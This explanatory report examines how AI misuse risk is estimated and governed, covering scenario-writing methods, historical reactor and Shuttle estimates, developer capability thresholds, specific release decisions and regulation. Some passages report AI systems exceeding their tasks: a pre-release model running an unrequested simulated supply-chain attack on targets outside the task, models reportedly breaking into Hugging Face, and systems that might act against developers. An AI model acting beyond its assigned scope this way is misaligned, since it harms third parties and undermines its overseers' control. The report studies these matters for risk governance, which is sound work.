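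The weakest part of the argument is P(X | not A), the risk if the calculation is flawed. Ord and colleagues accept that little is known about its value for the collider. In the example above, if it were one in a million instead of one in a thousand, the total would stay at about one in a million. An analyst therefore has to justify the higher value. This is easier for misuse than for black holes, because people have already released destructive worms and tried to make biological weapons.

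For estimates that aren't so tiny, the correction can raise or lower them. Suppose a model gives a 0.17% annual probability of an epidemic attack, and the analyst sees a 50% chance that the model is seriously flawed. If the analyst's guess without the model is 1%, the combined figure is 0.59%. If that guess is 0.01%, the combined figure is 0.09%. The argument is therefore strongest against a developer who claims that safeguards have made a catastrophe almost impossible.

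The best remedy is a second argument that doesn't share the first one's weaknesses. If two calculations both give a risk of one in a million, and each has an independent 1% chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is 1 in 10,000, and the total risk falls from 11 in a million to about 1.1 in a million. But if half the possible flaws are common to both, for example because the same panel supplied the numbers, the total is about 6 in a million. Ord and colleagues also recommend having a separate team look for flaws in the assessment, and checking whether the model correctly predicts smaller disasters, which is possible for cyberattacks but barely possible for epidemics.

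### Scenarios nobody wrote down

Two independent calculations can still omit the same attack if nobody has imagined it. Carpenter and colleagues divide catastrophes into those that have happened, those that someone has imagined, and those that God alone knows. Their proposal, "dark speculation", is a procedure for adding to the list of imagined ones. It repeats six steps:

1. An agency, which could be a government body, an insurer or a non-profit organisation, writes a detailed account of one catastrophe.
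2. Independent underwriters estimate its probability over a given period and the loss if it occurs.
3. Meanwhile, the underwriters revise their estimates for events that have really happened.
4. The agency combines all the estimates into a revised total.
5. It publishes the account and the new figures.
6. It writes another account, and the process starts again.

Each account has to specify who does what and in what order. One example describes a terrorist who uses an AI system to design a nerve agent and then spreads it on New York subway trains. The account can also identify points where someone could have prevented the attack. In this case, a suspicious request to the AI system could have prompted the authorities to check laboratories.

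Carpenter and colleagues separate the writers from the underwriters so that a frightening story doesn't automatically get a high probability. The underwriters have no stake in the story and can judge it nearly impossible.

The formal model compares this process with an analyst who doesn't speculate systematically and notices only a share π of the imagined risk. For each kind of catastrophe, with rate λ and average loss ξ, the analyst's estimate differs from that of the full process by

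(π − 1) × λ × ξ

Suppose the writers produce five scenarios, and the underwriters expect each to occur once in 1,000 years and cost $100 billion. Together, the scenarios add $500 million a year to expected harm. An analyst with π = 0.2 counts only $100 million of this. The analyst also underestimates the standard deviation of annual losses, putting it at $3.2 billion instead of $7.1 billion. In the model, if the analyst gets better at noticing risks over time, speculating helps most in the early rounds.

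These results follow almost directly from the assumptions. The model measures the analyst's error against the underwriters' estimates, not the true risk, and assumes that the underwriters' errors in judging losses average out to zero. If their probabilities are ten times too high, the five scenarios really add only $50 million a year, and the analyst's $100 million is much closer to the truth than the underwriters' $500 million. Carpenter and colleagues discuss such overanxious estimates, but their argument that separate underwriters would correct them depends on the underwriters being good at spotting exaggeration.

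They also assume each round is independent and that catastrophes arrive at a steady rate, though they acknowledge that real attacks may cluster. Writers may keep producing variations on familiar stories, and if two accounts overlap, adding their probabilities counts some of the risk twice. Publishing the accounts could also give ideas to attackers, who adapt to what defenders prepare for. Carpenter and colleagues suggest keeping some accounts private, though mainly to hide them from AI systems that might act against their developers.

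The total excludes any scenario nobody has imagined, however many rounds take place. Analysts should therefore say that it covers only the listed scenarios, and show any allowance for others separately. Dark speculation is still a reasonable way to lengthen the list, but no trial has yet shown whether its estimates are more accurate.

### Early studies of nuclear reactors

Before the 1970s, American regulators estimated that even the worst reactor accident would have effectively zero consequences for the public, because they argued that physical barriers would contain it. In 1966 experts recognised that this argument was wrong, since a molten core in a large reactor could breach those barriers.

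In 1975, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission published the first systematic estimate of reactor risk, the Reactor Safety Study (WASH-1400). The study used event trees and fault trees to calculate the chance of a core melting, which it put at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year. After heavy criticism, the commission partly rejected the findings in 1979.

By the end of 2011, the world's power reactors had operated for roughly 14,500 reactor-years, and the three best-known accidents, at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima, had melted five cores. That is one meltdown per 2,900 reactor-years, about seven times the estimated rate of 1 in 20,000. The comparison is unfair in some ways, because the study examined two American reactors, Chernobyl was a Soviet design, and a single tsunami led to all three meltdowns at Fukushima. With Chernobyl left out and Fukushima counted once, the rate is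 about three times the estimate. Even if the true rate were 1 in 20,000, there would be about a 16% chance of at least two accidents in that time, so the estimate may have been too low, but the record doesn't prove it.

Analysts can't treat neighbouring reactors as independent, any more than they can companies that run the same software. Three reactors melted down at Fukushima in 2011. If each had an independent 1 in 20,000 chance of melting down in a given year, all three would melt down in the same year only once in eight trillion years on average.

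The study was better at identifying the sources of risk. It found that apparently minor events contributed more to the risk than the dramatic failures regulators had concentrated on. The accident at Three Mile Island in 1979 began with minor faults of this kind, including a valve that stuck open. An estimate can therefore help people decide what to fix even when nobody should rely on the absolute probability it gives.

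### The Space Shuttle

NASA's early estimates were much further from the truth. Managers at first put the chance of losing a Shuttle and its crew at 1 in 100,000 per flight, while engineers thought it was closer to 1 in 100, according to a newspaper report quoted in *Re-assessing Risk Assessment* (Westgard, 2011). The Los Angeles Times' *Although Safer, Space Shuttle Is Still a Risky Ride* gives NASA's estimate before the 1986 loss of Challenger as 1 in 10,000, and a contractor's estimate soon afterwards as 1 in 78.

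By July 2005, two of 113 flights (1 in 57) had ended in disaster (The New York Times, 2005). The next table shows how likely at least two losses would have been under each estimate.

| Estimate | Risk per flight | Chance of at least two losses in 113 flights |
|---|---|---|
| Managers, in Westgard | 1 in 100,000 | Less than 1 in a million |
| NASA before Challenger, in the Los Angeles Times | 1 in 10,000 | About 1 in 16,000 |
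| Engineers, in Westgard | About 1 in 100 | 31% |
| Contractor after Challenger, in the Los Angeles Times | 1 in 78 | 43% |

The managers' number was too low by a factor of more than 1,000, but the case isn't good evidence against scenario models. IEEE Spectrum's *The Challenger Disaster* (1989) argues that NASA's resistance to probabilistic risk analysis contributed to the accident, and quotes the agency's former head of reliability as saying that "statistics don't count for anything". The contractor's estimate is harder to judge from the table, because the contractor already knew about Challenger. A fairer test uses only the 88 flights between Challenger and July 2005. At 1 in 78, the expected number of losses was about 1.1, and one occurred.

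*Shuttle Risk Progression* describes how NASA combined a later risk model with 30 years of flight experience to recalculate the risk at several milestones, starting with the first launch. According to a newspaper report that Westgard quotes, a NASA review of this kind put the risk at 1 in 9 for each of the first nine flights and 1 in 10 for each of the next 16, the last of which was Challenger's final flight. If those figures are right, even the engineers were too optimistic by a factor of ten.

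The recalculated figures are also estimates, and they benefit from hindsight. They imply only a 7% chance that the first 24 flights would all succeed, as they did. NASA may have been lucky, or the new figures may be too high. Those 24 successes couldn't have established how risky the flights were at the time, because they are consistent with a risk as high as 12% per flight.

Both fields provide more evidence of underestimates than overestimates, but people study them largely because the accidents happened, and an estimate ten times too high would have attracted less attention. Some forecasts about AI have been too high and others too low. It would therefore be a mistake to multiply every estimate of misuse by ten because the Shuttle's engineers were too optimistic.

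## How do developers and regulators use risk estimates?

AI developers mostly use capability thresholds, rather than numerical risk estimates, to decide whether to release a model. The Frontier Model Forum reports that these are the most common kind of threshold in its members' cyber policies. Capability thresholds are easier to apply than limits on risk, and they track risk better than the amount of computing used to train a model.

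### Current thresholds

The table paraphrases the thresholds in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework.

| Developer and version | Biological and chemical weapons | Cyberattacks |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Lower: significantly helps people with basic technical training make and use potentially catastrophic weapons. Higher: replaces the scarce experts needed to develop new ones | None |
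| OpenAI, April 2025 | High: helps people with basic technical training create known threats. Critical: helps experts develop highly dangerous new ones, or does the laboratory work without human intervention | High: automates attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or finds and exploits useful flaws. Critical: does this against many hardened critical systems without human intervention, or plans and executes new kinds of attack from a general goal |
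| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Gives attackers with low to medium resources enough help to add expected harm "at severe scale" | Gives enough help with high-impact attacks to add expected harm "at severe scale" |

Only Google DeepMind refers to expected harm, and it gives no figure for "severe". The Frontier Model Forum classes Google DeepMind's cyber threshold as a capability threshold, while Anterola and colleagues class it as an outcome threshold. Anterola and colleagues also point out that a model could reach OpenAI's High level without reaching Google DeepMind's threshold. This could happen if only a few vetted users had access to a very capable system.

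Anthropic's higher threshold is fairly specific about the attacker and the harm. The attacker is a team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading universities, which would otherwise have to recruit one of perhaps a few hundred specialists in the world. The weapon must have the potential to do at least as much harm as COVID-19. The baseline is a world with only the best AI models of 2023. The threshold covers what such a team could do, but it doesn't include an estimate of how many teams would try.

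These texts change often. Anthropic revised the higher threshold in May 2026 to fit the threat more closely. In February, it had dropped cyberattacks from the policy, an earlier version of which had not settled on a threshold for them. It still tests for cyber capabilities and builds safeguards against their misuse. In August, Axios reported that OpenAI would rewrite its safety rules after its models broke into Hugging Face.

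*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the policies of 12 developers against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Every developer scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate. Many thresholds depended on words such as "severe" or "acceptable" with no measurable definition. The scores cover only written commitments, so a developer could be more or less careful in practice than its policy suggests.

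### The decision on Claude Opus 5.5

Anthropic has two chemical and biological thresholds, CB-1 for known weapons and CB-2 for new ones. Its *System Card* for Claude Opus 5.5, published on 22 September 2026, treats the model as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2.

Anthropic assessed Opus 5.5 against the CB-2 threshold by comparing it with Claude Mythos 5.1, which had fallen below the threshold. Opus 5.5 differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1 across Anthropic's tests and had not improved on several of the weaknesses that had kept Mythos 5.1 below the threshold. Anthropic therefore released Opus 5.5 with the same expanded biological safeguards as the earlier Claude Fable 5 and Fable 5.1.

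The decision on Opus 5.5 is therefore no more reliable than the one on Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic made three weeks earlier. Anthropic expressed some uncertainty about its conclusion in that model's *System Card* (2026). MCNAIR independently reviewed the public evidence and found that the conclusion depended mostly on red-teaming by experts and non-experts. The model had failed to give them sound strategic judgement, expert-level ideas and well-calibrated technical advice. The newest automated test for CB-2 that MCNAIR knew of, an RNA design task, dated from May.

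This evidence is relevant to how likely one kind of attacker is to succeed. Anthropic's summary of the decision doesn't include the probability of an attack or the expected number of deaths. Readers can check whether the model still has the weaknesses, but they can't tell how much risk Anthropic thinks remains or how much it would have considered too much.

### The decision on GPT-6 Astra

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI said it could not rule out that its then-unreleased model GPT-6 Astra had reached the Critical level for cyberattacks. On 1 September it designated Astra its first model at that level. It began releasing the model two days later but limited the full cyber capabilities to a small group of testers. The public version refuses advanced cyber requests.

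"Cannot rule out" is a much lower standard of proof than "has shown". A developer that acts on the lower standard builds in a safety margin of unknown size. The definition of Critical also leaves out attackers, attempts and losses, so the designation doesn't imply any particular probability of harm.

On 28 September, the UK's AI Security Institute reported that a pre-release version of Astra, tested with OpenAI's cyber filters switched off, carried out a simulated attack through a software supplier in 29.2% of runs. Nobody had asked for the attack, and the targets were outside the task. The rate for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, was 6.3%. Like the practice-range results for Mythos Preview, these are rates per test run, not yearly risks.

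### Ratings in words

Anthropic also publishes overall assessments of risk. Its *Risk Report* (14 August 2026) describes risks with terms such as "low" and "unlikely". *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026) notes that two of the four threat models in Anthropic's report had become more serious since the previous report, though neither rose above "low". One of them, misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, went from "very low" to "low".

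The other concerned known chemical and biological weapons and resulted from a gap in Anthropic's safeguards. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the gap had lasted eleven months. The models were no more capable than before, but more people had been able to use them without the filters, so q in the access formula used earlier for the worm was higher than Anthropic had believed. Even a rough risk estimate can reflect such a change, which a capability threshold would miss.

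The words make it hard to tell how large the change was. A move from "very low" to "low" could mean that the probability doubled or rose a hundredfold. Wisakanto and colleagues avoid this problem by attaching a range of odds to each likelihood band.

### Setting the risk limit first

In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) propose first deciding how much risk is acceptable. A risk threshold is a limit on the probability and severity of harm, such as a maximum increase in the annual probability of an epidemic. Analysts then use a risk model to find the capability level at which a system would exceed that limit. This level becomes the capability threshold, and the developer relies mainly on it when deciding whether to release a system. US nuclear regulators use risk limits in a similar way to decide which safety requirements all plants must meet.

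Righetti's biological model can illustrate the calculation. Suppose a regulator allows an AI system to add at most 0.1 percentage points to the annual probability of an epidemic, and consider only the 20 million graduates in science and engineering. For each extra percentage point of them who could recreate a virus, the added probability is

20 million × 1% × 33% × 0.03 per million × 20% = 0.04%

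The limit therefore allows an increase of about 2.5 percentage points, from Righetti's baseline of 1% to about 3.5%. A developer could test for an increase of this size in a laboratory trial, but the trial would need roughly 550 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting it. Hong and colleagues had fewer than 80 in each group.

The result depends heavily on Righetti's radicalisation rate of 0.03 for these graduates. If the rate were 0.01, his lower reference point, the regulator could allow an increase of 7.6 points. At 0.1, his higher one, it could allow only 0.8. A trial can measure whether a model exceeds the capability threshold, but the choice of threshold still depends on uncertain assumptions about attackers.

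Koessler and colleagues want risk thresholds to inform decisions for now, but not determine them. A developer that exceeded one might have to notify its board or a regulator, or run further tests. They would give risk thresholds more weight if estimates became more reliable, and they consider regulators the most legitimate bodies to set the thresholds.

### The comparison with aviation

US aviation rules set the best-known numerical limit. Failures that would prevent a plane from flying on and landing safely should have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight-hour. At that limit, a fleet that flew 50 million hours a year would have one such failure every 20 years on average.

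Nobody can test a plane for a billion hours, so engineers calculate the probability of a catastrophic failure from the failure rates of its systems, which they can measure. If two independent systems each fail once in 100,000 hours, both will fail in the same hour only once in ten billion hours. This method is harder to apply to AI misuse because the attempt rate is mostly guesswork and attackers adapt.

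Aviation also has a natural unit of exposure, the flight-hour. An AI limit would need to specify a period, a region and the harms it covers. Koessler and colleagues suggest that 12 months might suit the business cycle, but building a biological weapon may take longer. How strict a limit is also depends on how many scenarios it covers. US rocket launches once had separate limits of 30 in a million for debris, toxic releases and blast. When regulators combined the three, they set the limit at 100 in a million, which kept the total allowed risk about the same. Keeping 30 in a million for the combined risk would have made the rule three times as strict.

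Setting a separate limit for each developer raises the same difficulty. If each of ten developers adds an independent 1% annual chance of a catastrophe, the annual chance of at least one is 9.6%. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic's first policy called for safeguards that would keep catastrophic risk acceptable and committed the company to pausing if it couldn't put them in place. The current policy separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry, on the grounds that a pause by one careful developer could leave the least careful ones to set the pace of development. This is a reasonable point about total risk, but Stelling and colleagues warn that developers who measure their risk against their competitors' could all lower their standards.

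Other industries don't agree on an acceptable level either. For accidents that kill 1,000 people, Koessler and colleagues cite limits from one in a million to one in 100 billion a year. British limits for transporting dangerous substances treat an annual probability above 1 in 10,000 as unacceptable for accidents of that size. Using the central estimate from the laboratory trial of mid-2025 systems, Righetti's model gives an increase of 0.017 percentage points in the annual probability of an epidemic, or about 1 in 6,000. The trial estimate is also consistent with no effect, but taken at face value, the increase exceeds the British limit, for an event that kills at least ten times as many people. A regulator who copied that limit would probably have had to restrict those systems. A regulator who thought the systems' benefits were much greater than those of a chemical shipment could defend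 a looser limit, but would have to specify it.

### What the law requires

The EU AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks. Developers can show that they comply by signing the Act's Code of Practice, published in July 2025, and giving the EU's AI Office a framework that meets the Code's criteria.

The Code requires more risk modelling than most developers' own policies do. For each systemic risk, signatories must develop scenarios, use at least state-of-the-art methods to model how the harm could come about, and estimate its probability and severity. They may express the estimate in words, as a range or as a number, so "unlikely" and "high impact" can be enough. They must also define measurable risk tiers in terms of model capabilities, and may add risk estimates to those definitions. The Code requires a safety margin but sets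 no maximum probability of catastrophe.

California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework that explains how they assess catastrophic risk and which thresholds they use. A developer that violates its own framework faces fines of up to $1 million per violation, though Stelling and colleagues note that it is legally unclear what counts as a violation. A vague framework is harder to violate than a precise one, which gives developers a reason to avoid numbers. Neither SB 53 nor New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, sets a probability of catastrophe above which a developer must hold back a system.

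Anthropic says its policy uses "catastrophic risk" in its plain sense, meaning the most severe harms, and addresses the statutory definitions in separate documents. An event could therefore be a catastrophe under California law but be much less severe than those Anthropic's thresholds address.

### Arguments about numerical limits

Supporters of numerical limits want to compare decisions. If a developer states that its biological safeguards leave 500 expected deaths a year and its cyber safeguards leave five, anyone can ask why it doesn't spend more on biology. Capability thresholds written in different terms don't allow that comparison. An auditor can also examine the inputs to a numerical estimate one at a time. Setting a limit in advance makes it harder to decide after the tests that whatever risk they revealed is acceptable, and it leaves developers free to find the cheapest safeguards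 that meet the limit.

Critics reply that, under a limit, a company that wants to release a system may be tempted to bias the inputs instead of the conclusion. It can choose a lower attempt rate or a panel likely to give low estimates, and the result will look more objective than a plain judgement would. Koessler and colleagues accept this objection and suggest that regulators check the estimates, or that separate assessors judge each step of an attack without estimating the total. These assessors would find it harder to aim for a particular result, but they might also miss connections between the steps.

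Critics rightly object to basing a release decision on a single uncertain estimate. The objection applies at least as strongly to verbal ratings, because a company can call a risk "low" without choosing any inputs, which leaves an auditor nothing to dispute.

### When the interval crosses the limit

Suppose the limit on added risk is again 0.1 percentage points a year. A developer's median estimate is 0.05 points, with a 90% interval from 0.005 to 0.5. If the distribution is lognormal, the formula from the previous section gives a mean of 0.13 points, and there is a 31% chance that the true value is above the limit.

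| Figure the developer compares with the limit | Value (percentage points) | Decision | Cut in risk needed first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 0.05 | Release | None |
| Mean | 0.13 | Add safeguards | 25% |
| Upper end of the interval | 0.5 | Add safeguards | 80% |

Everyone in this example accepts the same evidence and the same limit, but they could still reach different decisions depending on whether they compare the limit with the mean or the upper end of the risk estimate. The mean is the right figure if the limit is on expected harm. A regulator who wants 95% confidence that the risk is below the limit should use the upper end, although this would delay many systems that are in fact safe enough.

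Even with an agreement to use the mean, the developer could make the system pass by lowering the assumed attempt rate by a third, which would reduce the mean to 0.09 points. An auditor would have little basis for calling that change dishonest, because Righetti's two reference points for the rate differ by a factor of ten.

A regulator could reduce developers' freedom to choose their own assumptions by setting the attempt rate and the harm per attack for all of them. Each developer would then measure only how much its system improves an attacker's chances. This division would make sense because developers know their systems' capabilities and governments have intelligence on who might attack. The regulator's attempt rate might still be wrong by a factor of ten, but developers couldn't choose a rate to get a particular system released.
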